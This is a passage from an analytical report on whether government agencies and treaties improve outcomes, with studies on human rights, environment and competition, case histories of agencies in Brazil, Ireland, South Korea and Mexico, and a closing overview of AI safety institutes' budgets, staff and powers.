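Ratifying a treaty is even easier than founding an agency, because a government doesn't have to hire anyone. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui 2005) tested whether ratification reduces repression. It covered 153 states from 1976 to 1999 and scored each one every year from 1 (systematic repression) to 5 (rare repression), mostly using the US State Department's annual reports. Guatemala had ratified all six main UN human rights treaties by 1992, and its abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995.

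They compared two things. One was how many of the six treaties a state had ratified. The other was how many international non-governmental organisations had members among its citizens, a measure of its links to civil society abroad. After controlling for income, trade, democracy, population and past repression, they found that more treaties went with more repression, and more links with less. The table gives their estimated probability that an otherwise average state practises "widespread" repression, the middle level of the scale:

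| Type of state | No treaties | All six treaties |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy without links | 21% | 33% |
| Democracy with strong links | 14% | 26% |
| Autocracy without links | 32% | 46% |
| Autocracy with strong links | 24% | 37% |

Links to civil society lower the probability by 7 to 9 points, while ratifying all six treaties raises it by 12 to 14. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui suggest that ratification can shield a government from criticism by making it look respectable, and no treaty body can punish what it does next. At the same time, campaigners use the norms in the treaties to embarrass governments, whether or not those governments have ratified. The study can't distinguish the shielding effect from the simpler possibility that the treaties merely failed to stop governments that were already becoming more violent.

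The result for treaties is also fragile. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui gave each year its own baseline, in a model that left out past repression, the estimated effect of a treaty fell by half and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Ratifications and reported abuse had both risen over the period, and that shared trend accounted for part of the original finding. The effect of civil society links remained after the same change.

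Ramirez uses changes in reporting to explain why abuses seem to rise after a country founds an institution, whereas Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui argue that such changes do not explain why abuses seem to rise after a country ratifies a treaty. They drew a random sample of 15 countries and compared the State Department's sections on torture from before and after ratification of the torture convention. They concluded that ratification had not led to systematically longer or more detailed reports, but their own word counts make this doubtful. Of the 14 countries that had ratified, 11 had a longer section three years afterwards than three years before, and the median length rose from 164 words to 407. The department may have been writing more about every country by then, but the check included no countries outside the convention for comparison.

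Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) that monitors have gradually looked harder for abuse and counted more acts as abuse, so a country that treats people the same way it did in 1980 gets a worse score today. Once he corrected for the stricter standard, ratifying the torture convention was associated with better treatment rather than worse. The same correction would probably make NHRIs look more effective too, since governments founded most of them after monitors had begun to apply stricter standards.

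### Formal safeguards and complaints

In *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?* (2017), Katerina Linos and Tom Pegram examined whether the institution itself was effective, whereas the studies so far examined whether a country improved. They combined statistical analysis with case studies and found that formal safeguards, meaning protections and powers in the rules that govern an institution, contributed greatly to its effectiveness. This was true even in authoritarian and transitional regimes, where one might have expected the government to ignore the law.

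The power to handle individual complaints was particularly useful, partly for political reasons. A commission that only advises parliament is known mainly to lawyers and officials, and few people would notice if it closed. But if it has recovered thousands of people's pensions or got their relatives out of police cells, it has supporters all over the country, and a government that tries to weaken it risks their opposition. Linos and Pegram argue that complaint handling helps institutions build such broad support.

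Handling complaints also takes time, as many European data protection authorities have found. A very small agency that accepts complaints might therefore gain supporters but have no time for other work. Whether it should accept them probably depends on whether it can turn minor ones away.

Linos and Pegram's conclusion conflicts less than it seems to with that of Cole and Ramirez, who found that every type of institution helped. Sorting institutions into three types does not separate strong from weak ones, because a commission can have secure funding and search powers or neither. The two studies also measure different outcomes. An institution can resolve many complaints without changing the national level of torture, and torture can fall for reasons unrelated to the institution.

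Welch (2017), in *Domestic Politics and the Power to Punish*, argues that legislatures are more likely to let a national human rights institution punish the state when individual legislators are more accountable to the public. Such countries may treat their people better anyway, so some of the apparent benefit of strong powers could come from the politics that produced them.

### Emissions, forests and impact assessments

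In *The Effects of World Society on Environmental Protection Outcomes* (2005), Evan Schofer and Ann Hironaka did a similar study of emissions of carbon dioxide and of CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer. They argued that international institutions change actual outcomes when they are highly developed, last a long time, and reach several levels of society at once. Their analysis supported this for both types of emissions.

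CFCs are a favourable case because the 1987 Montreal Protocol limited production, restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and later paid poorer countries to switch to substitutes that chemical companies were ready to sell. No climate agreement of the time had anything comparable, so the carbon dioxide result is more relevant to weak institutions. It is also harder to interpret because, as with founding dates, almost any other worldwide trend could produce the same pattern.

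Later studies compared countries. In Hironaka's summary, states with close ties to world society tended to improve on deforestation, greenhouse gases, CFCs and pesticide use, though rarely by as much as people had hoped. Improvement often meant only that damage grew more slowly. Most of these studies measure a country's international ties, so they can't isolate what its environment ministry contributed. A country with many ties usually has a ministry, a green movement and foreign-trained scientists, any of which might be responsible for the improvement.

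Research on climate ministries comes closer to testing the effect of an agency. King's College London's *Dedicated climate ministry helps deliver emissions cuts research finds* describes a study of 169 countries from 2000 to 2021, which concluded that having a dedicated climate ministry helps to cut emissions. Of those countries, 38 had founded one at some point, and 8 of the 38 no longer had one by 2021. The researchers' explanation is that without such a ministry, responsibility for the climate is spread across energy, industry and environment departments and it is often unclear who has to act, while a climate ministry can press the others to do their part.

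The existence of a ministry may matter less than its budget. Harper, Restivo and colleagues, in *Environmental Spending and Forest Loss*, compared 70 low- and middle-income countries and found that higher government spending on environmental protection was associated with less forest loss. This is one of the few results that link agency funding to a physical outcome in poorer countries. But countries that spend more may also have fewer corrupt officials or less pressure from cattle ranchers, which could partly explain the association.

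Environmental impact assessments are a test of Hironaka and Schofer's view that a procedure can have consequences even where it exists mostly on paper. They began in the United States and spread to more than 100 other countries. The review *Environmental Impact Assessment* reports that, at their best, they have made officials consider less damaging alternatives and have led to some projects being changed or cancelled. Typical results are less impressive. *The interminable issue of effectiveness* (Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2004) analysed studies of outcomes and found that assessments played a limited role in whether officials approved projects and how developers designed them, mainly because they fed only passively into the decisions.

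Both findings can be true. Suppose a country carries out 500 assessments a year, of which 490 change nothing and 10 stop a project. Researchers reviewing ordinary decisions would find almost no effect, but if the 10 stopped projects included the worst dams and mines, the procedure might still have prevented a good deal of damage. To find out, researchers would have to measure the damage avoided as well as the share of decisions affected.

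### Competition laws and the agencies that enforce them

Economists can test whether a competition law works by checking whether it shrinks markups, the gap between what firms charge and what production costs them. *Imports, Entry and Competition Law as Market Disciplines* (2007), by Hiau Looi Kee and Bernard Hoekman, examined industries in developed and developing countries. It found that having a competition law had no significant direct effect on markups, although a law might help indirectly by allowing more firms into the market. Foreign competition did more to hold down prices.

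*Competition Policy and Productivity Growth* (2013), by Paolo Buccirossi and four co-authors, relates competition policy to productivity growth in 22 industries in 12 OECD countries between 1995 and 2005. Its indices of competition policy cover an agency's independence, powers and resources as well as the content of the law. Better competition policy was associated with faster productivity growth. The link was strongest for the agencies' institutional design and their action against cartels and dominant firms, and weaker for merger control.

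The effect was also larger in countries with good legal systems. A competition agency can fine a cartel, but if judges take nine years to decide the appeal, or reliably overturn the decision, other firms have little reason to worry. This resembles Welch's finding about independent courts, which came from a very different area of policy.

Together, the two studies suggest that enforcement matters and that a statute alone does little. This inference needs some care, because Kee and Hoekman included poor countries and measured markups, whereas Buccirossi and his co-authors looked only at rich countries and measured productivity. All 12 of those rich countries had working agencies, so the study compared good agencies with better ones. Its results can't be used to estimate how much a country gains when an agency goes from three investigators to thirty.

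### Governments that found agencies are different anyway

Nearly all this evidence shares a weakness that researchers call the selection problem. Governments choose whether to found an agency and how many resources to give it, and the reasons for their choice may also affect the outcome.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 countries have equally bad human rights records and that human rights commissions have no effect. Half the countries have reforming governments, which will reduce abuse by 20 percent over ten years. In the other half, abuse will stay the same. Reforming governments are more inclined to found commissions, so 40 of them do, compared with 10 of the others.

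| | Countries with a commission | Countries without one |
|---|---|---|
| Reforming governments | 40, abuse falls 20% | 10, abuse falls 20% |
| Other governments | 10, no change | 40, no change |
| Average fall in abuse | 16% | 4% |

The averages are (40 × 20 + 10 × 0) / 50 = 16 percent and (10 × 20 + 40 × 0) / 50 = 4 percent. A researcher who compared them would credit the commissions with a reduction of 12 percentage points that they did not cause.

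Comparing reformers only with other reformers would remove the false effect, but nobody records a government's sincerity, so researchers use stand-ins such as a democracy score. Suppose the score misclassifies a fifth of the countries in each cell of the table. Among the countries it labels as reformers, 34 have a commission (32 real reformers and 2 others) and 16 don't (8 real reformers and 8 others). Abuse falls by an average of 32 × 20 / 34 ≈ 18.8 percent in those with a commission and 8 × 20 / 16 = 10 percent in the rest. The false effect is still 8.8 points, and it is the same among the countries labeled as non-reformers. Controlling for a score that is right four times out of five therefore removes only about a quarter of the error.

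Selection can also hide a real benefit. If foreign critics push the most abusive governments into founding commissions, countries with commissions may look worse than the rest even if every commission helps. This might explain some of the poor results for treaties. But when a government opens an agency at the height of a scandal, conditions may improve afterward only because an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

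All these studies use some form of statistical control, which helps only with factors researchers can measure. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui controlled for past repression, a sensible choice because it predicts the next year's repression well. They also tried to address selection by relating each year's repression to treaties and other conditions from earlier years. This guards against the possibility that repression led to ratification instead of the reverse, but not against the possibility that a government's character drives both.

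Another method, matching, pairs each country that has an institution with a similar country that lacks one. Welch left it to later researchers because his main variable combines two yes-or-no conditions, and matching on both is difficult. Matching would still have depended on how similar the countries were on measured characteristics.

Researchers can also compare each country with its own past, which removes the influence of anything about the country that stays the same, such as its colonial history. But this doesn't remove the influence of other changes that happen around the time an agency is created. Aklin and Urpelainen linked new environment ministries to transitions to democracy, so the effects of a transition could be mistaken for those of the ministry. Similarly, a party that wins an election on climate policy may open a climate ministry and tax petrol in the same year, and the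 tax's effects could then be mistaken for the ministry's.

Buccirossi and his co-authors made the most serious attempt to deal with selection. They used instrumental variables, which requires finding a factor that changes competition policy but doesn't affect productivity in any other way. If productivity still responds to the part of competition policy that this factor explains, a country's general competence is less likely to be the cause. The method's weakness is that researchers can argue that the factor has no other influence on productivity, but can never fully test it.

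The cleanest solution is random assignment. Human rights commissions are not assigned by lottery, but the UN Human Rights Council used one to set the order in which it would review every state's record, so states reviewed early did not differ systematically from those reviewed late. The reviews led governments to grant more amnesties to political opponents and put more officials on trial for abuses. They also led governments to create fewer truth commissions, possibly because governments wanted to conceal evidence. Outside scrutiny can therefore change what governments do, even without a power to punish.

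Cole and Ramirez's results offer some indirect evidence about selection. Indonesia's commission was followed by improvement even though a dictator founded it for show, which shouldn't happen if new commissions are merely a sign of a reforming government. But the international pressure that persuades a dictator to open a commission may also persuade him to release prisoners, in which case the commission may not have caused the releases.

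### How long it takes, and what helps

The five-year figure comes from a single study of one kind of agency. It fits with Schofer and Hironaka's emphasis on persistence, but they did not estimate a delay for ministries. There is also little evidence about longer periods. Welch gives 1996 as the most common year to found an NHRI, and an institution from that year was only eight years old when Cole and Ramirez's data ended. Their results can't show whether the gains lasted for twenty years or faded after ten.

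The length of the delay also depends on the date from which it is measured. If an agency has no commissioners for its first three years, as happened at the Philippine privacy authority, an effect that appears five years after the founding law follows only two years of work. This may be another reason agencies seem slow to have an effect.

The findings are more consistent about the conditions under which agencies make a difference. Courts matter for both torture and competition policy. Having links to outside campaigners is associated with less repression in both democracies and autocracies, and Linos and Pegram's findings on complaints suggest that ordinary users can also protect an institution. These conditions are all separate from an agency's own staff and budget, so a small agency with independent judges, active campaigners and a public that uses it may achieve more than a larger one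 without them.

The studies disagree most about places where those conditions are missing. Simmons expects little from a human rights treaty in a harsh autocracy, while Linos and Pegram find that formal safeguards help institutions even under authoritarian governments. An autocrat may tolerate a commission that settles complaints about pensions and prison food, and its safeguards may let it do that well. Stopping the security police from torturing a dissident is much harder, and an average over all the commission's work would not show whether it could do so.

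## Case histories: agencies that grew, stalled or were abolished

Case histories can partly explain why one agency hired fifty people or lost them, because they show the order of events. Statistical studies that compare many countries can't. For example, if an agency's budget doubled before a scandal broke, the scandal didn't cause the increase.

These case histories can't be used to estimate how often agencies grow, stall or are abolished, because scholars and journalists write about agencies to which something happened. Hardly anyone writes the history of an office that opened with four staff in 1995 and still has four. The selection below has the same bias, since all five agencies gained real capacity at some point, which many never do, and four of them later lost staff or independence or were abolished.

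### Brazil's environment agencies

At the 1972 Stockholm conference, Brazil led the developing countries that distrusted the agenda, arguing that a country shouldn't sacrifice growth for a cleaner environment. Its delegates' opposition to regulation drew strong criticism, according to *Turn to pollute*, a history of air pollution under the military dictatorship. Yet in October 1973 the same government created a Special Secretariat for the Environment (SEMA), which its first head, Paulo Nogueira Neto, called a direct result of Stockholm. He began with an imposing title, two rooms and three employees (Silveira 2019, *Entre o desenvolvimento econômico e os debates sobre meio ambiente*).

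SEMA could study problems and propose standards, but it could not fine anyone. It depended on donations and transfers from other parts of government. Its advisory council had so little authority that the members lost interest and stopped meeting. In Silveira's reading, the government wanted to answer foreign pressure without delaying its plans for new industry and the settlement of the Amazon.

Nogueira Neto, who taught zoology at the University of São Paulo, kept the job for twelve years. He later said that he went around talking about the environment without any backing and gradually made progress that way. Other ministries stopped seeing SEMA as an obstacle to development. In 1981 SEMA got permission to hire administrators and graduates, and Congress passed a national environmental law that Nogueira Neto had helped to draft. Opponents with influence in business asked President João Figueiredo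 for 13 vetoes, and he refused 11 of them. The law set up a national council that could issue binding standards and gave environmental agencies powers to act against polluters. These gains took eight years under a dictatorship and apparently owed a good deal to Nogueira Neto's patient work, although most of this account comes from him.

The civilian government that took office in Brazil in 1985 placed SEMA in a new ministry for urban development and the environment. In 1989 Congress merged it with the forestry, fisheries and rubber agencies to form Ibama, the federal environmental enforcement agency. Brazil created a separate environment ministry in 1992, the year it hosted the Rio Earth Summit. Araújo (2024), in *Evidence-Based Environmental Protection?*, follows Ibama from its founding, drawing partly on written answers from six long-serving employees. She ran the agency from 2016 to 2018,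 so she is not a neutral observer.

The merger gave Ibama plenty of staff, but they had poor transport, little technology and contradictory rules on penalties. Congress put the penalties into one law in 1998, and in 2002 Ibama held a competitive examination to recruit environmental analysts. In 2004 the government of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva launched a plan against Amazon deforestation that involved 17 ministries under the president's chief of staff. That year the national space research institute also began sending Ibama satellite alerts of new clearings, so inspectors could go where the clearing was happening. Deforestation in the Amazon fell by 83 percent between 2004 and 2012. Araújo's interviewees credit monitoring and enforcement, though lower crop prices and an agreement among soy traders probably helped too.

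Brazil's environmental enforcement staff fell by more than half after about 2010, by two different counts. Ibama had 1,311 enforcement officials in 2010 and 591 in 2019, according to Brasil de Fato's *From Lula to Bolsonaro* (2020), which reports that the agency had hired nobody since 2014. Brasil de Fato's *Brazil has lost over half of its environmental inspectors* (2025) counts federal inspectors differently and reports about 1,800 in 2009, 630 in 2021 and 771 in June 2025.

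Jair Bolsonaro, whose government was openly hostile to Ibama's work, became president in January 2019. Most of the inspectors Ibama lost must have left before then, because an agency doesn't lose 700 people to retirement in a year. Earlier governments had not replaced people who left. As teams shrank, Ibama took longer to close penalty cases. The average time had fallen from five years and seven months in 2005–2012 to under three years in 2014, but it rose back above four years in 2015 and 2016.

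Bolsonaro's government abandoned the Amazon plan and cut the authorised budget for inspections by 40 percent in constant prices, from R$112 million in 2019 to R$68 million in 2020. The cut also blocked outside funding. The Amazon Fund, which spends mainly Norwegian and German donations, had a contract to pay R$47 million a year for helicopters and vehicles, but Ibama could not spend the money because it no longer had room in its own authorised budget. Inspectors issued 8,391 violation notices in 2021, compared with 19,645 in 2010. An environment ministry working group also considered merging Ibama with the national parks agency, ICMBio (Ministério do Meio Ambiente, 2021), but the merger never happened.

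Lula returned to office in 2023 and the agencies began to recover. Ibama's *Edital nº 1* (2025) opened a new recruitment examination, and ICMBio had the largest budget in its history in 2025. The environment ministry (MMA) says budgets and staff have been restored and that Amazon deforestation in 2025 was 50 percent below its 2022 level. The staff association disagrees about staffing, and told Brasil de Fato that Ibama was short of about half the environmental analysts it needed and that more than half of all federal inspectors were already eligible to retire.

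Deforestation halved although the number of inspectors had risen by only about a fifth from its low point. Ibama's head, Rodrigo Agostinho, partly explains this in Mongabay's *We're getting back on track* (2025). He didn't have enough people to inspect every sawmill in the Amazon, so in 2023 his staff searched the timber tracking system from headquarters and found the equivalent of 100,000 truckloads of illegal wood. They cancelled the quotas, then visited the sawmills where they had found fraud. Ibama had kept its data systems and some of the people who understood them, so a friendlier government could get results without waiting to hire more staff.

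### Ireland's Data Protection Commission

Ireland has had a data protection commissioner since 1989. It was a minor office for most of the next 25 years, and in 2006 the government moved it from Dublin to Portarlington, a small town in the midlands, under a scheme to disperse the civil service. By then Google had opened its European headquarters in Dublin, and Facebook followed in 2008. An office designed to oversee Irish banks and hospitals became responsible for companies with hundreds of millions of users.

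In 2011 Max Schrems, whose later case reached the EU's highest court, sent the office 22 complaints about Facebook. The commissioner responded by auditing the company. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, revealed that US agencies had access to data held by large technology firms. Politicians elsewhere in Europe began to ask who was supervising those firms. In 2014 the office had about 30 staff and a budget of €1.9 million.

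That October the Irish government doubled the budget for the following year and announced a new Dublin office. The court's ruling for Schrems came a year later and the General Data Protection Regulation was adopted in April 2016, so neither can have caused this first increase. But European governments had been negotiating the regulation since 2012, and Irish ministers knew roughly what was coming. From 25 May 2018, the regulation made the authority in a company's main European base its lead supervisor for the whole EU. Ireland therefore had a fixed deadline, and many foreign regulators would notice if it was unprepared. The commission had a budget of €7.5 million and 85 staff in 2017, and €16.9 million, nine times the 2014 figure, and 145 staff in 2020. By 2024 it had 260 posts.

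The government's motives were probably commercial as well as legal. Technology companies pay a large share of Ireland's corporation tax, and a supervisor that other countries distrusted would have encouraged them to take over its cases. The extra money did not come from fines, which go to the national treasury.

Enforcement lagged behind the hiring. The commission first fined a large technology company under the new regulation in December 2020, when it fined Twitter €450,000. The same month it proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million. Authorities in other countries objected, the European Data Protection Board told the Irish commission to reconsider, and the final fine, in 2021, was €225 million. Two years later the commission had not planned to fine Facebook's owner, Meta, over its transfers of data to the United States, but the board instructed it to, and it fined Meta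 €1.2 billion. The money and the deadline had given the commission the capacity to run such cases, but other regulators had to push it to use its full powers.

### South Korea's National Human Rights Commission

Kim's study traced the founding of South Korea's commission largely to international campaigners. Hwang (2017), in *The Myth of the Self-Restraining State*, gives the government a bigger role. Korean leaders wanted other countries to recognise theirs as a *seonjinguk*, an advanced country, and by the 1990s advanced countries were expected to have such a commission. Hwang argues that outside pressure mattered only as far as the government let it, and identifies President Kim Dae-jung's Nobel Peace Prize in 2000 as the catalyst for ending the dispute between activists and the justice ministry over the commission's independence. The commission opened in November 2001 and had about 180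 posts the following year.

The commission can only make recommendations, and it soon made some that the government disliked. In March 2003 it opposed the Iraq war while President Roh Moo-hyun was preparing to send troops. In 2004 it called for the repeal of the National Security Act, a law against pro-North Korean activity that earlier governments had used against dissidents. Roh tolerated this, and Hwang treats Roh's presidency as the period when the commission consolidated its position.

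Lee Myung-bak won the next election. Before he took office in February 2008, his transition team proposed putting the commission under the president's office, but dropped the idea after protests at home and from the United Nations. In October 2008 the commission found that police had used excessive force against crowds protesting American beef imports. In March 2009 the cabinet cut the commission's posts by 21 percent, from 208 to 164.

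Ministers called the cut an efficiency measure, and critics called it revenge for the police findings. The timing fits the critics' account, but Lee's team had targeted the commission before it made any findings about his government, so the cut may not have been a response to them. The commission took the dispute to the Constitutional Court and lost in 2010, when the judges held that a body created by an ordinary law, rather than by the constitution, couldn't bring that kind of case. By then the commission's chairman had resigned, and Lee had replaced him with a law professor who had little background in human rights.

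The international accreditation committee reacted late. It postponed its decision on the commission three times in 2014 and 2015 and renewed the A rating in 2016, so the commission never lost its top grade.

The commission's latest trouble began after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and parliament impeached him. In February 2025 a majority of the commissioners voted to recommend that the Constitutional Court protect Yoon's right to defend himself at his impeachment trial. Human rights groups were appalled that the commission's concern was for the man who had sent soldiers to parliament. They complained to the accreditation committee, which decided in March 2025 to open a special review. The trouble came from a change in who sat on the commission, a matter in which South Korean governments have always had a large say. Its staffing and powers were as strong as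 they had been a year earlier.

### Mexico's data protection institute

Mexico's former privacy regulator, later named INAI, began as a transparency agency. After the 2000 election ended seven decades of one-party rule, a group of journalists and academics campaigned for a freedom of information law. Congress passed one in 2002, and the institute opened the following year to hear appeals from people whose requests the government had refused. A 2010 law also made it responsible for protecting personal data held by companies. In 2014 Congress amended the constitution to make the institute autonomous, with seven commissioners chosen by the Senate.

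By 2016 the agency had 867 employees and a budget of about $58 million, among the largest of any data protection authority in the world. Those figures overstate its capacity for privacy work, because the same people also handled freedom of information. Even so, few authorities had comparable resources, and hardly any had such strong legal protection.

Andrés Manuel López Obrador, who became president in December 2018, said repeatedly that the institute was useless and cost a billion pesos a year. In March 2023 he vetoed two commissioners whom the Senate had chosen. That left four in office from April, one fewer than the quorum. The institute still had hundreds of staff and a full budget, but it couldn't decide cases for almost five months, until the Supreme Court let the four proceed in August.

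In February 2024 López Obrador proposed a constitutional amendment to abolish the institute along with several other autonomous bodies, but he lacked the two-thirds majority it required. In June his party and its allies won that majority in the lower house and came close to it in the Senate. Congress passed the amendment in November under his successor, Claudia Sheinbaum, and the institute closed in March 2025. An anti-corruption ministry took over its privacy work, so officials who answer to the president now supervise how other officials handle personal data.

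The data protection institute's capacity did not save it from abolition. Its size may even have hurt it. An office with ten employees would have been a poor target for a president who promised to cut waste, and it would have forced far fewer ministries to hand over documents. But the same reform spared the central bank and the national statistics institute, which were also autonomous and were larger, so size alone doesn't explain the abolition. Investors would have reacted badly to an attack on the central bank, whereas the data protection institute's regular users were journalists, researchers and campaigners, who protested loudly but had few votes.

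The case shows only that a government that wants to be rid of an agency can abolish it even if it has enough staff, money and legal status. Capacity might still protect an agency in more ordinary conditions, for instance from a finance minister looking for easy savings.

### The life cycles of competition agencies

All of these histories concern single agencies. In *Lifecycles of Competition Systems*, Kovacic and Lopez-Galdos (2016) look for patterns among the roughly 100 competition systems that governments had created since the late 1980s. They use a database on the institutional features of 130 systems, reviews by international organisations, and interviews and visits in about forty countries. Many of their judgments rest on the interviews. They acknowledge that former officials flatter themselves and that lawyers who have lost a case hold grudges, and they tried to correct for this by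 interviewing many people and checking opinions against observable facts.

Kovacic and Lopez-Galdos find three typical paths. Some agencies rise fast and then fall, often because a gifted first leader leaves. Their main example is Venezuela's agency. Others never get going after the law passes. The Dominican Republic's agency trained its staff and ran public education, but five years after its creation the government still hadn't appointed the official who had to approve any enforcement case. A third group improves slowly, with setbacks. The study includes agencies to which little happened, but it doesn't report how many of the 100 systems followed each path, so it can't be used to calculate a base rate.

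By one estimate, it takes 20 to 25 years to tell whether a competition agency has become established. Most of that time goes on things an agency can't hurry. Companies challenge almost every power it tries to use, and most agencies spend at least a decade defending themselves in court. Universities have to start teaching competition law and economics before agencies can hire trained staff. Basic skills also develop slowly. Kenya's authority carried out its first unannounced search of a company just after its fifth anniversary, and Serbia's did so in its tenth year. Observers can't judge whether an agency depends on its leader until the leader has changed several times.

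Early verdicts on new agencies are unreliable. In the mid-1990s, the most admired new agencies in Latin America were those of Peru, Argentina, Venezuela and Brazil. Twenty years later, only Brazil's had kept its reputation, while those of Chile and Mexico, which had attracted little notice earlier, were also successes. Even two decades of good work may not protect an agency. Poland's office was considered a model for the region on its twentieth anniversary, but the government dismissed its head in 2014 and announced in late 2015 that it would dismiss her successor too. Ukraine's agency had made uneven progress for twenty years when war and economic crisis led to a 70 percent budget cut.

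They rank funding, skilled staff, competent courts and political support high among the things that help. They also advise young agencies to take on only what their staff can finish. Pakistan's relaunched commission won praise for challenging several powerful industries at once, then got stuck in litigation that it didn't have the staff to manage.

Mexico's competition commission was a slow success. It started work in 1993 as part of a programme of trade liberalisation, according to Mexico's own account in the OECD's *Challenges Facing Young Competition Authorities* (2009). Judges delayed its work for most of its first decade with injunctions over procedure. Congress amended its law in 2006 and again in 2011, according to *Competition policy in Mexico*, a presentation on the commission's growth. The 2006 amendment came two years after an OECD review recommended stronger powers. The commission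 did not take on Telmex, the dominant telephone company, until well into its second decade. A constitutional reform made it autonomous in 2013, but the redesign and a change of leadership led 17 of its 18 top managers to leave by 2015.

The Mexican authority recovered from that as well. Arslan (2024) finds that between 1999 and 2018 it imposed more sanctions for monopolistic practices than the US antitrust agencies combined. In 2016 it was 23 years old, which Kovacic and Lopez-Galdos consider old enough for a reasonable judgment, and they judged it favourably.

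The amendment that abolished the data protection institute also dissolved this commission, according to Chambers' *Antitrust Litigation 2025* (2025). PYMNTS reports that the commission's budget for 2025, its last year, was less than a third of what it had asked for. Chambers reports that a National Antitrust Commission attached to the economy ministry replaced it. The new commission has a wider mandate and tighter deadlines but started on a constrained budget, a lawyer noted in Pérez-Llorca's *Budget, the first challenge for the new antitrust authority* (2025). Greenberg Traurig's *Outlook 2026 Mexico Antitrust and Competition* forecasts delays while the authority adjusts to less money and fewer staff.

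The two Mexican agencies lost their autonomy at the same time and for the same reason, so they are little more than one piece of evidence about abolition. Mexico ended up with a separate competition body but no separate privacy body. Its trade agreement with the United States and Canada requires each country to maintain a national competition authority, but requires only a legal framework for personal data. The treaty kept a competition agency in existence but did not secure its independence or budget.

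### What came before growth and decline

The table sorts the main turning points in the five histories by what preceded them, but does not imply that one caused the other.

| What came first | Before growth | Before decline or abolition |
|---|---|---|
| Change of government | Brazil 1985, 2003, 2023; South Korea 1998; Mexico 2000 (transparency), 2012 (both agencies) | South Korea 2008; Brazil 2019; Mexico 2018, then a much larger majority in 2024 |
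| Scandal | Ireland 2013, the Snowden disclosures | None |
| Legal duty with a deadline | Ireland 2016–2018 | None |
| Dedicated income | Brazil from 2016, from foreign donors | None, but budget cuts blocked its use in Brazil in 2020 |
| Outside review | Mexico's competition commission 2004; Ireland 2015, the EU court | None |
| Organised constituency at home | Brazil 1981; South Korea 1998–2001; Mexico 2000–2002 | None |
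| No single event | None | Brazil 2010–2018, retirements left unfilled |

In these cases, the most common event before an agency grew or declined was a change of government. Some of this is coincidence. South Korean presidents serve a single five-year term, so two-fifths of all dates fall in a president's first two years. But most of these cases have better evidence than timing. Lee's team announced its plans for the commission, and López Obrador spent years explaining why he wanted to abolish the institute.

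Organised supporters at home helped to create or strengthen agencies in three countries, but could not save the Mexican institute or stop the cuts in South Korea. They seem to have more influence when a government wants something from them, such as a reputation for reform, than when it has already decided to do without their approval. In 2008, South Korean protests stopped the plan to put the commission under the president. A year later, protests failed to stop a staff cut, which was less dramatic and easier for ministers to present as routine administration.

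Only Ireland's case involved a legal duty with a deadline, and only Ireland's agency grew without a serious reversal. A single case can't prove much, and Ireland was also rich and had unusual commercial reasons to pay for the agency. But it probably mattered that the duty came from a European regulation, which an Irish government can't repeal. In Mexico, a majority could rewrite the constitution in a few months. Foreign authorities also had a direct interest in Ireland's performance and could overrule its decisions, whereas South Korea's accreditation reviewers could only threaten to lower a grade.

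None of the five agencies had a secure income of its own. Ibama came closest with its foreign donations, but those turned out to need the government's permission.

The longest decline was at Brazil's environmental inspectorate, which shrank by half because the government didn't replace people who retired. No single event triggered it. Nobody announced a cut, and for most of the 2010s no hostile president was in office. Such losses rarely make the news, so they are probably more common than a list of five well-documented agencies suggests.

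## The record of AI safety institutes from 2023 to 2026

It took decades to see whether the older agencies would grow, stall or shrink. The oldest AI safety institutes are three years old, and governments have published much more about the institutes' launches than about their staff and budgets.

The table covers the ten members of the international network, plus Germany, India and China, which are outside it. Some figures date from an institute's launch and may be out of date. "Joint tests" are the network's shared testing exercises. A member with that entry may also have published its own work.

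| Government | Founded | Host | Budget | Staff | Legal basis | Powers over developers | Published evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | November 2025 (announcement) | Industry department | A$29.9 million at launch | Unknown | Government decision | None | Joint tests |
| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation department | C$50 million over five years | Unknown | Government decision | None | Joint tests |
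| European Union | January 2024 | European Commission | Unknown | More than 125 (2025) | Commission decision, AI Act | Can demand information, test models and impose fines | Joint tests |
| France | January 2025 | Defence and security secretariat, economy ministry | Unknown | Unknown | Government decision | None | Joint tests |
| Japan | February 2024 | State IT promotion agency | Unknown | About 30 (2025) | Government decision | None | Joint tests |
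| Kenya | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Joint tests |
| Singapore | May 2024 (designation) | Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the host centre (2022) | Unknown | Government decision | None | Joint tests |
| South Korea | November 2024 | State electronics research institute | Unknown | 30 planned for 2025 | AI Basic Act | None | Joint tests |
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | Science department | About $80 million a year | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | Government decision | None | Many, covering over 30 systems |
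| United States | November 2023 | NIST | $10 million a year | Unknown | Government decision | None | Several, until it stopped publishing in 2026 |
| Germany | June 2026 | Cybersecurity office, network agency | Unknown | Unknown | National Security Council decision | None | Unknown |
| India | January 2025 | IT ministry | Unknown | Unknown | Government decision | None | Unknown |
| China | February 2025 | Association of existing research bodies | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

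Founding dates are available for twelve of the thirteen, budgets for five and staff numbers for four, one of which is only a plan.

Only the EU's AI Office has powers over developers. South Korea's institute is apparently the only national one with a basis in statute, the AI Basic Act, which has been in force since January 2026. Elsewhere, a government could generally close its institute without asking parliament.

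The institutes' budgets bear little relation to the size of their national economies. Canada's C$50 million comes to about US$7 million a year, not far below the American budget, although the American economy is roughly thirteen times as large.

### An assessment of 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) rates how ready 24 countries are to govern advanced AI. The index records an institute's existence and its funding as separate items. Its researchers used laws, budgets, official websites and similar records to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country. They grouped the answers under 22 indicators and placed the country in one of five tiers for each indicator. The top two tiers stand for "relatively stable arrangements".

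| Area | Ratings in the top two tiers | Strongest indicator | Weakest indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting standards, 16 of 24 countries | Resources and implementation, 7 |
| Monitoring and response | 44% | Spotting risks, 16 | Registering and auditing AI systems, 6 |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% | Joining international bodies, 14 | Sharing risk information across borders, 7 |
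| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure by developers, 10 | Incident reporting, 6 |
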